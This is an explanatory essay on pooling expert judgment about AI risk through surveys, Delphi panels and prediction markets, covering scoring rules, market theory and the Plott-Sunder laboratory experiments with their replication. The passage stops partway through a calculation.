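# Laboratory markets and the pooling of expert judgment on AI risk

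## Three ways to pool what experts know

Information aggregation combines knowledge that many people hold separately into one estimate, often a probability. Military planners and economists have worked on this problem since the mid-twentieth century, and it now arises again with the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose a government wants the probability that criminals will use an AI system to shut down a hospital network within two years. A security engineer knows how slowly hospitals patch their software. A researcher at an AI company has watched an unreleased model break into test machines. Someone who follows ransomware gangs has a fair idea which gangs would try it. Each has what economists call a private signal, which is evidence that the other participants don't have.

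To get a single number from a group of experts, people have mostly used surveys, Delphi panels (surveys run in several anonymous rounds, with feedback) or prediction markets, in which participants trade contracts on the outcome. It is hard to say how well any of these has worked on a real question, because nobody knows everything the participants knew. Since the 1980s economists have therefore built small markets in the laboratory, where the experimenter gives participants the evidence and can calculate the best possible answer from it.

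### The coin example

*Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments* (Healy, Ledyard and colleagues, 2008) compared markets with polls in an experiment that used coins. A small example based on that experiment shows what pooling means. A coin of type X lands heads with chance 0.2, and a coin of type Y with chance 0.4. The experimenter secretly picks a type at random and shows each of three people a few flips that the others do not see: two tails (TT) to the first, HTT to the second, and HHTT to the third. The task is to estimate the chance that one more flip of the same coin lands heads.

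Before seeing any flips, a person should put the chance of heads at 0.3, halfway between the two types. Each head doubles the odds that the coin is type Y, because a head is twice as likely from type Y as from type X (0.4 against 0.2). Each tail multiplies those odds by 0.75, because a tail is only three quarters as likely from Y (0.6 against 0.8). The chance of heads is then 0.2 plus 0.2 times the probability, calculated from these odds, that the coin is type Y.

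| Evidence | Odds of Y to X | Chance of type Y | Chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: TT | 0.56 | 0.360 | 0.272 |
| Second person: HTT | 1.13 | 0.529 | 0.306 |
| Third person: HHTT | 2.25 | 0.692 | 0.338 |
| All nine flips | 1.42 | 0.587 | 0.317 |

The bottom row is the pooled-information benchmark, the probability a perfect reasoner would give after seeing every participant's signal. It doesn't establish whether the coin lands heads 20% or 40% of the time, but it is the best estimate anyone could make from nine flips. Healy and colleagues scored each method by how far its final estimate lay from this benchmark.

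The plain average of the three private answers is 0.305, which is close, but partly by luck, since the evidence here points in different directions and nearly cancels. If each of the three had instead separately seen HHTT, all of them would say 0.338, and any average of their answers would also be 0.338. Yet the twelve flips together put the odds on Y at 2.25 × 2.25 × 2.25, about 11.4, and the chance of heads at 0.384. Averaging ignores the fact that three people reached the same view on different evidence.

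### Expert surveys

In an expert survey, each person answers the question once, and the organizers report the mean or median answer. Respondents only need to give a number, perhaps with a range or a sentence of explanation, and don't need to confer with one another.

Arithmetic gives a modest reason to use the median or mean of experts' answers. Dalkey (1969) pointed out in *The Delphi Method* that the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers, and that the error of the mean never exceeds the average individual error. So an organiser who cannot tell which expert is best does at least as well, on average, by using the mean as by picking one expert at random. Dalkey also warned that a group holds at least as much misinformation as any one of its members, as well as at least as much information.

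A survey that pays a flat fee, or nothing, relies on goodwill. An organiser can instead pay by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect to earn most by reporting the probability they actually believe. Many reasonable-looking formulas fail this test. Suppose an organiser pays one dollar times the probability the respondent gave to the outcome that occurred on a coin toss. Someone who believes the chance of heads is 0.3 and reports r expects to earn 0.3r + 0.7(1 − r) = 0.7 − 0.4r dollars, which is highest when r is zero.

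Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, lists several formulas that avoid the problem. The logarithmic rule pays

a + b × ln(r),

where r is the probability the respondent gave to what actually happened, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants that set the size of the payment. Under this rule the same person expects a + b × (0.3 ln r + 0.7 ln(1 − r)), which peaks at exactly r = 0.3. The quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, has the same property and charges people for the squared gap between report and outcome.

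All of this gets an honest number from each respondent, but the organiser still has to combine the numbers. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, regarded this as the big unsolved problem with scoring rules, because many different bodies of evidence can lead to the same stated probability and the reports alone do not show how to combine them.

### Delphi panels

The Delphi method comes from RAND, a research institute founded to advise the US Air Force. In the early 1950s Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts (four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer) how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and further questionnaires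 narrowed them to between 167 and 360. The work stayed secret for about a decade, until Dalkey and Helmer described the procedure in a 1963 journal article, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*.

The Delphi method was a reaction against committees. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, complained that committees tend to follow whoever talks most, who may not know the most, that much of the talk is irrelevant, and that members feel pressure to compromise. Delphi therefore keeps the answers anonymous, routes all communication through the organisers, and takes a statistic such as the median as the group's answer, so members don't have to agree. Opinions normally still differ in the last round.

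In the Delphi method, each expert first answers a questionnaire alone. The organisers send back the median and the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, and invite revisions. Anyone whose answer still lies well outside that range has to justify it. The organisers summarise and circulate the justifications, collect counter-arguments, circulate those too, and ask for new estimates. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. Practitioners have since tried many variants, but *Generating evidence using the Delphi method* (Khodyakov, 2023) still lists anonymity, repeated rounds, feedback and a statistical group answer as the method's defining characteristics.

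In the coin example, the first round would give 0.272, 0.306 and 0.338, with a median of 0.306. If all three participants then write down the flips they saw, anyone who can do the multiplication arrives at 0.317 in the second round. If they write only that type X "seems likelier", the others learn the direction of the evidence but very little about its strength. Participants in an iterated poll, a simpler relative of Delphi, give no reasons. They state probabilities over repeated rounds and see only the group average between rounds.

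Experts have to do much more in a Delphi study than in a survey. They write out their reasoning, read other people's, and come back several times. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested whether language models could stand in for the human panellists. They estimate that a typical three-round study with human experts takes three to four months, and that the experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

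### Prediction markets

A prediction market replaces the questionnaire with a contract, an asset whose payment depends on which of several possible states of the world turns out to be true. The simplest kind pays $1 if an event occurs and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the event has a 60% chance should buy at any price below $0.60 and sell at any price above it. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, interpret the price as the market's probability for the event. They assume that traders are indifferent to risk, which they find reasonable when the stakes are small. If a question has several states, the organiser can list one contract for each, which makes a full set of contingent claims. Exactly one of them will pay, so the prices should add up to roughly $1.

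A trader has to put up a stake (sometimes in play money), follow the market for as long as trading lasts, and judge whether the current price is wrong. Traders never have to state a probability or explain anything. How a trade happens depends on the mechanism.

In a **double auction**, traders post offers to buy and sell and trade with one another, as on a stock exchange. *Prediction Markets* (Roughgarden, 2016) gives an example using the rules of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university-run exchange for bets on elections. One trader offers to buy ten contracts at up to $0.50, and another offers to buy five at up to $0.60. A third offers to sell ten at $0.70 or more, but nobody will pay that. A fourth offers to sell ten at $0.50 or more. The higher bid takes priority and each trade happens at the older order's price, so the second trader buys five contracts at $0.60 and the first buys the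 other five at $0.50. Anyone who takes the latest trade as the market's estimate would now put the probability at 0.50.

Each of those trades needed someone on the other side. Hanson describes the extreme case of a thin market, one with few traders or few trades. A single trader has information about an event, and all the others are aware of their own ignorance. Nobody will trade with the informed person, so the knowledge is never reflected in a price.

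A **parimutuel market** works like racetrack betting. All the stakes go into one pool, and those who backed the true state divide it. If people buy 100 one-dollar tickets and 30 of them are for heads, a winning heads ticket pays 100/30, or $3.33, and the share of tickets for heads, 0.30, serves as the probability of heads. Nobody has to find a trading partner, but each new ticket changes the payout on all the old ones, so early bettors do not know their odds until betting closes.

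Hanson designed the **market scoring rule** with thin markets in mind. It is an automatic, subsidised market maker that lets one person at a time move the published probability for a reward or a loss. Each person who changes the probability receives the scoring-rule payment for the new report and gives up the payment for the report it replaced. With the logarithmic rule, the constant a cancels and the trader's payment is

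b × ln(new probability of the true outcome ÷ old probability of the true outcome).

For example, with b = 100, a trader who raises the published probability from 0.5 to 0.8 gains 100 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5) = 47.0 if the event happens. If it does not, the trader loses 91.6, because the probability of that outcome fell from 0.5 to 0.2. A trader who believes the probability is 0.8 expects to gain 0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6, or about 19.3, and no other move has a higher expected gain.

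The payments to successive traders mostly cancel, so the sponsor pays only for the change from the opening probability to the last one. If the market opens at 0.5 and the last trader is certain and right, the sponsor pays 100 × ln 2, or 69.3. The sponsor cannot lose more than this, however many people trade. With eight states that start equally likely, the limit is 100 × ln 8, about 208.

Roughgarden shows that the same rule can operate as a shop that always has contracts for sale. If traders have bought q₁ contracts on the event and q₂ against it, the price of the first kind is

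e^(q₁/b) ÷ (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)),

and a purchase costs the resulting change in b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)). Moving the price from 0.5 to 0.8 means buying 138.6 contracts for 91.6, and if they pay out the profit is again 47.0. A larger b means that each purchase moves the price less and that the sponsor stands to lose more.

This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the last price is a good one. Suppose a market on the coin opens at 0.3 and the three people trade in turn. The first, who saw TT, moves the price to 0.272. The second saw HTT and, on that evidence alone, would say 0.306. But if the second person infers from the lower price that the first saw two tails, the right move is only to 0.278. The third, reasoning the same way, moves the price to 0.317, which is the benchmark. If each person instead ignores the price and reports a private estimate, the market finishes at 0.338, the estimate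 of whoever went last. The rule rewards honest reports when each person trades only once, but Roughgarden points out that a trader who can come back later may profit from misleading the others first.

### Four features of AI risk questions

A question about a coin is about as simple as a forecasting question gets. AI risk questions are harder in at least four ways, and the experimental and field evidence has some bearing on each.

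AI risks have many linked parts. Whether an AI-assisted attack closes a hospital depends on whether a model can write the malware, whether a gang can get hold of the model, and whether the hospital's defences hold, and the answer to each affects the others. Lorenz and Fritz describe risk models as networks of such conditional quantities, and cite a safety assessment of five American nuclear plants for which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of parameters. Researchers have begun to convene panels on AI-assisted cyberattacks too. These networks are hard for a market to cover because the number of combinations grows quickly with each added question. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and a full set of contingent claims would need a contract for each one.

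Often only a few people have relevant knowledge. For example, a few dozen people may have seen the test results of an unreleased model, and most of them probably work for the company that built it, which may not allow them to discuss the results, let alone trade on them.

Scoring rules and all three trading mechanisms pay out when a question resolves, meaning that its true answer becomes known and forecasts can be scored. Hanson assumes that someone can eventually check the answer without much controversy. A question about AI in 2050 will not resolve for decades, and some quantities never resolve. For example, the chance that an attacker with given abilities gets past a given defence is a rate under stated assumptions, and as Lorenz and Fritz note, any single attack is consistent with a wide range of rates.

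Finally, much of what the experts know comes from the same public papers, benchmark results and incident reports. In the coin example, when three people each see HHTT in separate flips, each says 0.338 and the benchmark is 0.384. When all three watch the same four flips, each still says 0.338, but the benchmark is also 0.338. An organiser who has only the three numbers cannot tell which case it is.

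## What theory says prices can reveal

Most research on prediction markets goes back to an argument about central planning. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no planner can collect all the knowledge an economy runs on, because it is scattered among separate people in fragments that often contradict each other. He thought that prices let people act on this knowledge anyway. Suppose a source of tin dries up. The few people who know this look for substitutes or bid for the remaining tin, the price rises, and tin users everywhere economise without ever learning the cause. The price brings about the result that "one single mind" with all the information could have reached.

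That single mind resembles the pooled-information benchmark, but Hayek made no claim that a price is an accurate probability. His tin users only need to know that tin has become scarcer, and he thought their adjustments were probably never perfect. He also conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may command scientific knowledge best, though someone still has to choose them. He thought planners lacked knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine stands idle. AI risk questions draw on both kinds. What models will be able to do in two years is partly a scientific question, while only a hospital's technicians may know that its software is three updates behind.

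### Three predictions for one market

To test Hayek's idea, economists had to specify what traders learn from a price. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2020) compares three models of this, using a market that Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder designed in the 1980s. An asset is worth 50, 240 or 490 laboratory francs, with equal probability. The experimenter tells each trader one value that the asset does not have. Half the traders are told one of the two wrong values and half are told the other, so they could work out the true value by combining their information, but no trader can do so alone.

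Suppose the true value is 490. Traders who know that it isn't 50 expect the asset to be worth 365 on average, halfway between 240 and 490. Traders who know that it isn't 240 expect 270, halfway between 50 and 490.

The prior information model assumes that traders use only their own signal and learn nothing from prices. Traders who expect 365 buy at any lower price and, if they have enough money, push the price up to 365. The maximin model assumes more cautious traders, who pay no more than the lowest amount the asset could still be worth. That is 240 for those who have ruled out 50, and 50 for the rest, so the price is 240. The rational expectations model assumes that prices reveal everything the traders collectively know, so the price is 490.

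| True value | What traders know | Rational expectations | Prior information | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Not 240, or not 490 | 50 | 270 | 50 |
| 240 | Not 50, or not 490 | 240 | 365 | 240 |
| 490 | Not 50, or not 240 | 490 | 365 | 240 |

The maximin and rational expectations models predict different prices only when the true value is 490, so correct prices in the other two cases may just reflect cautious trading. Under the prior information model, an outsider who sees a price of 365 cannot tell whether the asset is worth 240 or 490.

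To get from 365 to 490, traders have to work out what the others know, partly by noticing which offers are missing. A trader who has ruled out 50 knows that the value is 240 or 490. If it were 240, the other half of the market would have ruled out 490, so they would value the asset at 145 and happily sell it for 200. If nobody offers to sell at 200, the others must have ruled out 240, and the value must be 490. Traders who have ruled out 240 can learn from a bid. Anyone who bids 300 must have ruled out 50, because traders with either of the other signals would pay 270 at most. Corgnet and colleagues work through the case in which the true value is 50, where the absence of bids between 270 and 365 shows that nobody has ruled out 50.

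This is difficult for traders, who have to know which signals the experimenter could have handed out, assume that the others trade on theirs in the obvious way, and notice when an expected offer is missing. A missing offer may also mean that the other traders are slow or are holding out for a better price. Corgnet and colleagues quote the economist Roy Radner, who wrote in 1982 that these models need computing capacity "far beyond what is realistic". Laboratory tests of the three models have given mixed results.

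### Why anyone would trade

A trader who reasons as carefully as the rational expectations model requires should also ask why anyone else is willing to trade. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) prove that private signals give traders no reason to trade under three conditions. The traders start with holdings that no further trade could improve for everyone, they agree on how to interpret new evidence, and it is common knowledge that they all find the proposed trade acceptable. Common knowledge means that each trader knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on. Traders could then only be hoping for a favourable bet, and the other side's willingness to take it is a sign that the bet is bad.

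Their example involves a bet between two people, here called Ann and Ben, on whether the outcome will be A or B. There are five possible reports, and both people know how likely each combination of report and outcome is:

| Report | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Ann can tell only whether the report is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}, and Ben can tell only whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. Under a proposed bet, Ben pays Ann a dollar if the outcome is A, and Ann pays Ben a dollar if it is B. Suppose the report is 3. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, so she puts the chance of A at two thirds. Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3, so he puts the chance of B at two thirds. Both want the bet, although A and B are equally likely when the report is 3.

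Now suppose that each thinks about what the other's acceptance means. Ben would refuse the bet after report 1, because he would recognise it and know that A was likely. So if Ann had seen "1 or 2", Ben's acceptance would tell her that the report was 2, which favours B, and she would refuse. By the same reasoning, Ben would refuse if he had seen "4 or 5", because Ann would accept only if the report was 4, which favours A. Ann has in fact seen "3 or 4", so she can conclude that Ben will accept only if the report is 3, which would make the bet even. If she dislikes risk at all, she turns it down, and so does Ben.

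The price can still move without any trade. Milgrom and Stokey prove that when the market reopens after the signals arrive, there is always an equilibrium in which the change in prices reflects all the private signals together. There may be other equilibria that reveal less. It is hard to see how the information would get into the price if the people who hold it have nothing to gain by trading.

Trade can happen despite the theorem when someone is prepared to lose money. This could be uninformed traders, who bet for fun or to insure themselves and lose money to better-informed traders, or it could be a sponsor. Under Hanson's market scoring rule, the sponsor accepts a limited loss, so a trader with new evidence can expect a profit even if everyone else is equally careful. People like Ann and Ben in the first version, who overlook what the other's acceptance means, will trade without any subsidy.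 A market restricted to a few dozen specialists in AI security would probably need one, because it might have no casual gamblers and each specialist would know that the others were well informed.

### Contracts that can leave the price stuck

Even with a subsidy, traders might not move the price all the way to the pooled-information benchmark, because they may hide what they know to profit from it later, as Roughgarden warned. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) allowed for this and found that whether the price reaches the benchmark depends on the contract.

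A contract is non-separable if, for some starting odds, every trader would value it at the same price whatever signal they receive, even though its true value may be different. Otherwise it is separable. Ostrovsky proved that for separable contracts the price approaches the pooled-information benchmark by the end of trading in every equilibrium, even when traders behave strategically. The proof covers both a market scoring rule and a market with uninformed traders. It assumes that traders share the same starting odds, are indifferent to risk, and can revise the price any number of times before trading closes.

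The proof uses an imaginary outsider who sees only the prices and whose beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled while the contract's value was still in doubt, separability would guarantee that at least one trader could expect to profit by moving the price, and that this profit would not shrink to zero over time. A trader who passed it up forever would not be maximising earnings, so the doubt cannot last.

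Contracts that pay in exactly one state are always separable. So are contracts whose value is the minimum, maximum, median or sum of the traders' signals, or any quantity that always rises or always falls with that sum. The coin example belongs to this last group because each person's flips add a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds, and the chance of heads rises with the total. Theory therefore predicts that careful traders would reach 0.317.

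In the standard example of a market failing to pool information, Ann and Ben each privately see an independent random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a contract pays $1 if their bits differ. Whichever bit Ann sees, Ben's is equally likely to match it or differ, so she values the contract at $0.50. Ben values it at $0.50 for the same reason. If the price opens at $0.50, neither has a reason to move it. It stays there even though both know that their two bits together determine whether the contract pays.

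Repeated polling would not help, because both would answer 0.5 in every round. A Delphi panel that circulated only numbers would fail for the same reason. If Ann could write "I saw a 1", one round would be enough.

A contract on an AI risk can be separable even when the risk depends on a combination of facts, as many do. Suppose an attack on a hospital succeeds only if a model can write the malware, a gang has access to the model and the hospital's defences are weak, and a different trader knows whether each condition holds. A contract on the attack then pays the minimum of three yes-or-no signals, so it is separable. A contract that pays if any one of several things goes wrong is also separable.

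Prices may not reveal what traders know when the meaning of one fact depends on another. Suppose a hospital's systems fail if exactly one of the hospital and its supplier has updated its software. A trader who knows only that the hospital has updated cannot tell whether this makes a failure more or less likely. An organiser who suspected such a link could list a separate contract for each of the four combinations, and the trader could then buy the two in which the hospital has updated. This is impractical for ten such facts, which would require 1,024 contracts.

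Complete failure also depends on the odds being exactly even. If Ben's bit were 1 with a chance of 0.51, Ann would value the contract at 0.51 after seeing a 0 and at 0.49 after seeing a 1. Ben could read her bit from the price and move it to 0 or 1. Ostrovsky notes that small changes like this would let truthful traders pool their information, but leaves partly open what strategic traders would do. In a real market, where prices may move by a cent or two for no reason, Ben would be unlikely to notice the difference between 0.51 and 0.49.

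Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, point out that a small change in what traders privately know can also make a separable contract non-separable. They show that if traders can buy extra signals during trading, nearly all contracts allow aggregation once the signals are cheap enough.

Other theorems identify conditions under which agreement can be trusted. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong, 2022) shows that when people announce their beliefs in turn and arrive at similar ones, they have pooled their information, provided their signals are independent given the outcome. The two bits break this condition, because once someone knows that the bits differ, either bit determines the other. *A Note on Prediction Markets* (2017) covers cases in which each stated probability can come from only one signal.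 For example, an expert who starts with no view about a coin's bias and sees seven heads in ten flips will put the chance of heads at 8/12. No other number of heads in ten flips gives that answer, so a listener can infer the seven heads. This works even when two experts have seen some of the same flips, provided that each knows how many flips the other saw and how many they shared. Experts on AI risk who have read the same reports rarely know this about one another.

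### When traders do not know the odds

The theorems so far assume that traders can put exact odds on each state before trading begins. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2024), in *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, argue that this is unrealistic for rare or unfamiliar events. They assume instead that traders consider a range of possible odds and judge each trade by the odds least favourable to it, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

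Their main example is a contract that pays $1 if a referendum leads to Brexit, Britain's departure from the European Union. The other two possible states are a vote to remain and a cancelled referendum. Ann learns only whether the referendum is cancelled, and Ben learns only whether the country has voted to remain. Suppose the true state is Brexit. By pooling their information, Ann and Ben could rule out the other two states and conclude that the contract is worth $1.

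If both start by giving each state a one-third chance, Ann rules out cancellation and moves the price to 0.50. Ben can tell from this that the referendum went ahead. He already knows that remain did not win, so he moves the price to 1.

Now suppose that Ann and Ben think the chance of Brexit is somewhere between zero and one third, with the other two states equally likely, and that the market opens at a price of zero. Ann leaves the price alone, because raising it would lose her money under the odds that make Brexit impossible, while leaving it alone loses her nothing. She would do the same if the referendum were cancelled, so Ben learns nothing from her, and he leaves the price at zero for similar reasons. This happens even though the contract pays in exactly one state and is therefore separable. It also happens however narrow the range of odds is, as long as it runs from zero to something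 above zero.

The opening price matters here, though it would not if traders had exact odds. At an opening price of 0.30, Ann would leave the price alone if the referendum went ahead and cut it to zero if it were cancelled, so Ben could tell which had happened. The sponsor does not know in advance which opening prices will work, and Galanis and colleagues construct cases in which several do not.

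Galanis and colleagues call a contract strongly separable if it allows aggregation even among traders like these. A contract is strongly separable if, whatever has already become public, somebody always knows its exact value. One example is a contract that pays if the referendum takes place. Ann always knows what this contract is worth, so she sets the right price at once. But an outsider who sees that price learns only whether there will be a vote, and nothing about the result. Galanis and colleagues also prove that no contract is strongly separable for every possible distribution of knowledge among the traders, whereas a contract that pays in just one state is always separable. To choose a strongly separable contract, the sponsor of a market on a new kind of AI accident would need to know roughly who knows what. There might also be nobody who knows the contract's exact value.

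### Prices and average beliefs

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) complained that researchers cited Hayek to justify treating prices as probabilities but offered no formal analysis. He analysed a simple market in which risk-neutral traders hold different beliefs, have budgets unrelated to those beliefs, and stake their whole budget on whichever side looks favourable.

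At a price of 0.75, a trader with $100 can buy 133 contracts on the event, while a trader who bets against it pays 0.25 per contract and can buy 400. The number of contracts on each side must be equal, so the market needs three traders who favour the event for each one who opposes it. The price therefore settles where it equals the share of traders whose belief is higher than the price. Manski showed that at a price of p, the average belief can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². In October 2002, a contract on Saddam Hussein losing power by the following June traded at 0.75. On these assumptions, three quarters of the traders put the chance above 0.75, but the average belief could have been anywhere from 0.56 to 0.94.

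Manski regarded prices near zero or one as the most informative because the interval is narrowest there. But at a price of 0.05 the interval still runs from 0.0025 to 0.0975, or from one chance in 400 to nearly one in ten, which is a large difference for a catastrophic risk. The result also holds if traders move their beliefs part of the way towards the price.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that few people stake everything they have on a small edge. They gave traders logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them. Such a trader buys

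wealth × (belief − price) ÷ (price × (1 − price))

contracts. With wealth of $100, a belief of 0.6 and a price of 0.5, that is 40 contracts for $20. Because purchases rise in a straight line with belief, the price comes out exactly equal to the average belief when wealth and belief are unrelated.

When Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed other degrees of risk aversion, the price was usually within a percentage point of the average belief if beliefs were spread evenly over a ten-point range. The gap grew when beliefs were more spread out, and was generally largest when prices were close to zero or one. Their reply to Manski is therefore weakest for unlikely catastrophes on which experts disagree widely. They also examined the 2004 US presidential election, when a contract on George W. Bush traded at 0.55 and polls found that 62% of people thought he was the likelier winner. Under every set of assumptions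 they tried, the average belief consistent with both figures was close to 0.55. This is reassuring, but their model predicts the smallest errors for prices near the middle.

*Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) shows that logarithmic utility is the only kind that makes the price equal the average belief however beliefs are distributed. Even then, the result fails if wealth and belief are related, because richer traders have more influence on the price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz see a possible benefit in this, since traders who have been right before may have become richer.

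The result also fails when the event would affect traders' wealth outside the market. Suppose an accident would cost every trader half their wealth. They would buy contracts that pay out after an accident as insurance, which would push the price up. By He and Treich's formula, if traders on average put the chance of an accident at 5%, the price would be about 9.5%. Employees who hold shares in an AI company could be in this position if they traded on accidents at that company.

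Manski and these critics all asked whether the price matches the average belief, which may differ from the pooled-information benchmark. If three people separately saw HHTT in the coin example, a price equal to their average belief would still be too low. Traders can close that gap only by learning from one another's trades, and Manski's model largely leaves out such learning.

Manski suggested asking people for their probabilities directly and paying them by a proper scoring rule. Organisers could choose whom to ask, and would see how far opinions differ, which a price does not show. They would still have to decide how to combine the answers, a problem Hanson identified.

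## The first laboratory markets and the attempt to replicate them

To see how traders behave, Plott and Sunder began with a simpler market than the three-value one described above. In an experiment published in 1982, some traders knew the true state and the others did not, so nobody had to combine separate pieces of information. The uninformed traders only had to notice what the informed ones were doing. After a few rounds, prices revealed the true state, and almost all the contracts ended up with the traders who stood to earn most from them.

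In *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, Plott and Sunder (1983) then studied the harder case, in which no single trader knows the state. They published a revised version in 1988, and later researchers often cite it as proof that markets pool information.

### Three series of markets

Plott and Sunder ran eleven markets, with eight or twelve traders in each. The traders were students at the University of Chicago's business school, the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad. They traded by calling out bids and offers in a double auction. Each market lasted between 7 and 23 periods. At the start of a period, each trader learned one of the two states that had not occurred, as in the earlier example. At the end of the period, the contracts paid out according to the true state,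 and the traders began again with fresh money and contracts.

Plott and Sunder initially expected the rational expectations model to predict prices fairly well. In their Series A markets, traders bought and sold a single contract that was worth different amounts to different people. In one Chicago market, it paid four traders 70, 160 or 300 francs in states X, Y and Z, and paid the other four 230, 90 or 60. If the state was X, the model predicted that the price would go to 230 and the second group would hold all the contracts.

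In Series A, according to the 1983 paper, the rational expectations model came closer to the final prices than the prior information model in only one of eight comparisons. In a Caltech market, prices drifted upward over time and differed little between states. The traders captured 47% of the possible gains from trade on average, compared with nearly 100% in the 1982 experiment.

The Chicago payoffs suggest why. A bid of 170 could come from a member of the first group who has ruled out X and expects 257 on average, or from one who has ruled out Y and expects 199. It could also come from a member of the second group who has ruled out Z and expects 179. The bid is therefore compatible with every possible signal. Plott and Sunder did not tell traders what the contract was worth to anyone else, so a trader who saw the bid could learn very little from it.

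An outside observer would have had trouble spotting the failure. Plott and Sunder checked whether someone could have profited in the Series A markets by following mechanical rules, such as buying whenever the price had risen by five francs. Each rule did worse than buying and holding at least as often as it did better. The markets had no easy profits, which economists often treat as a sign that a market is working well, even though prices were far from the pooled-information benchmark.

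After Series A, Plott and Sunder assumed the opposite, that markets would never pool information, and looked for a design that would disprove it. Series B kept the different payoffs but replaced the single contract with contingent claims. These markets worked much better. The two groups of traders captured 93% and 87% of the possible gains on average, and prices ended close to the values the rational expectations model predicted.

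The order of offers shows how the information got out. Suppose the state is X. A trader who has ruled out Y knows the Y contract is worthless to everybody, so offering to sell it carries almost no risk. Traders who have ruled out Z see this offer, infer that the seller has ruled out Y, and conclude that the state must be X. They then bid for the X contract. In 12 of 18 periods, the opening move was an offer to sell a contract the seller knew was worthless. Plott and Sunder put the probability of this happening by chance at 20% per period. In 15 of the 18 periods, the first move in the contract on the true state was a bid to buy.

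Series C used a single contract again, this time with the same value for every trader. The same twelve people traded in both Ahmedabad markets below. Each price is the average over the last period in which that state occurred, with the contract's true value in brackets.

| Series C market | State X | State Y | State Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmedabad, new traders | 84 (50) | 240 (240) | 449 (490) |
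| Ahmedabad, the same traders again | 126 (125) | 369 (375) | 517 (525) |
| Caltech | 50 (50) | 240 (240) | 489 (490) |

State Z is again the most informative, because the maximin model predicts only 240, 375 and 240. The new Ahmedabad traders' average price in state Z reached 449 only in the twelfth period, after 291 in the first, 256 in the ninth and 348 in the eleventh.

Series B and C had only five markets between them. In all five, final prices were closer to the rational expectations prediction than to either rival. If the models were equally good, the chance of all five markets favouring rational expectations would be one in 32, or 0.031, the significance level Plott and Sunder reported. No set of five markets could have given a stronger result on their test. The markets were also not fully independent, since the same group of students traded in two of them.

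Robert Forsythe and Russell Lundholm (1990), in *Information Aggregation in an Experimental Market*, looked for the conditions under which a market works in the difficult case, where a single contract has different values for different traders. They found that prices reached the rational expectations level when traders had experience of the market and also knew one another's payoffs, but that neither condition was enough by itself. This fits Plott and Sunder's Series A, where traders did not know one another's payoffs and the more experienced groups mostly did no better than the beginners. The comparison between those groups is rough, because most of the experienced groups also had three kinds of trader instead of two.

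Plott and Sunder claimed only that markets "can" aggregate information, and warned in 1988 that "not all markets can be depended upon" to do so. Corgnet and colleagues give several examples of later papers that dropped this qualification and cited the study as showing that prices converge to the true value.

### The replication

Several later experiments with a single contract had found large pricing errors, so Corgnet and colleagues ran Series B and C again. They registered their plan in advance and followed the original procedures closely, using the same sequence of states and having a person run the auction at a whiteboard. The auctioneer did not know the rational expectations prices. The instructions correctly stated that someone had drawn the states from a bingo cage before the experiment, but did not mention that this had happened about thirty years earlier. The only deliberate change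 to the markets was to double the exchange rate between francs and dollars, to allow for the higher cost of living.

Corgnet and colleagues ran each of the five markets four times, for a total of 20 sessions compared with the original five, with twelve people in each session. They recruited 144 undergraduates at Chapman University in California, some of whom came back for the two markets that required experienced traders. They chose this sample size to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Plott and Sunder had found.

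The 2020 working paper compares each model's predictions with prices in the last period in which each state occurred, as Plott and Sunder had done, because traders have had the most time to learn by then. Across Series B and C, prices were closer to the predictions of the prior information model than to those of the rational expectations model, and the difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.048). The rational expectations model predicted the direction of price changes between trades better than the prior information model did, but not significantly better than the maximin model.

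The results for contract holdings and traders' earnings were a little more mixed. The rational expectations model predicted holdings better than the prior information model in Series B, and it predicted earnings better than both rivals in Series C, but neither advantage appeared in both series. The eight sessions with only experienced traders did not support the model on these measures either.

Corgnet and colleagues then calculated how much a reader should change their mind. Take someone who began by giving a 50% chance to the claim that the rational expectations model predicts prices in such markets better than the prior information model. If the claim is true, the original study had a 94.6% chance of detecting it. If it is false, the study had a 5% chance of a false alarm. After reading Plott and Sunder, this person should believe the claim with probability

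(0.946 × 0.5) ÷ (0.946 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.95.
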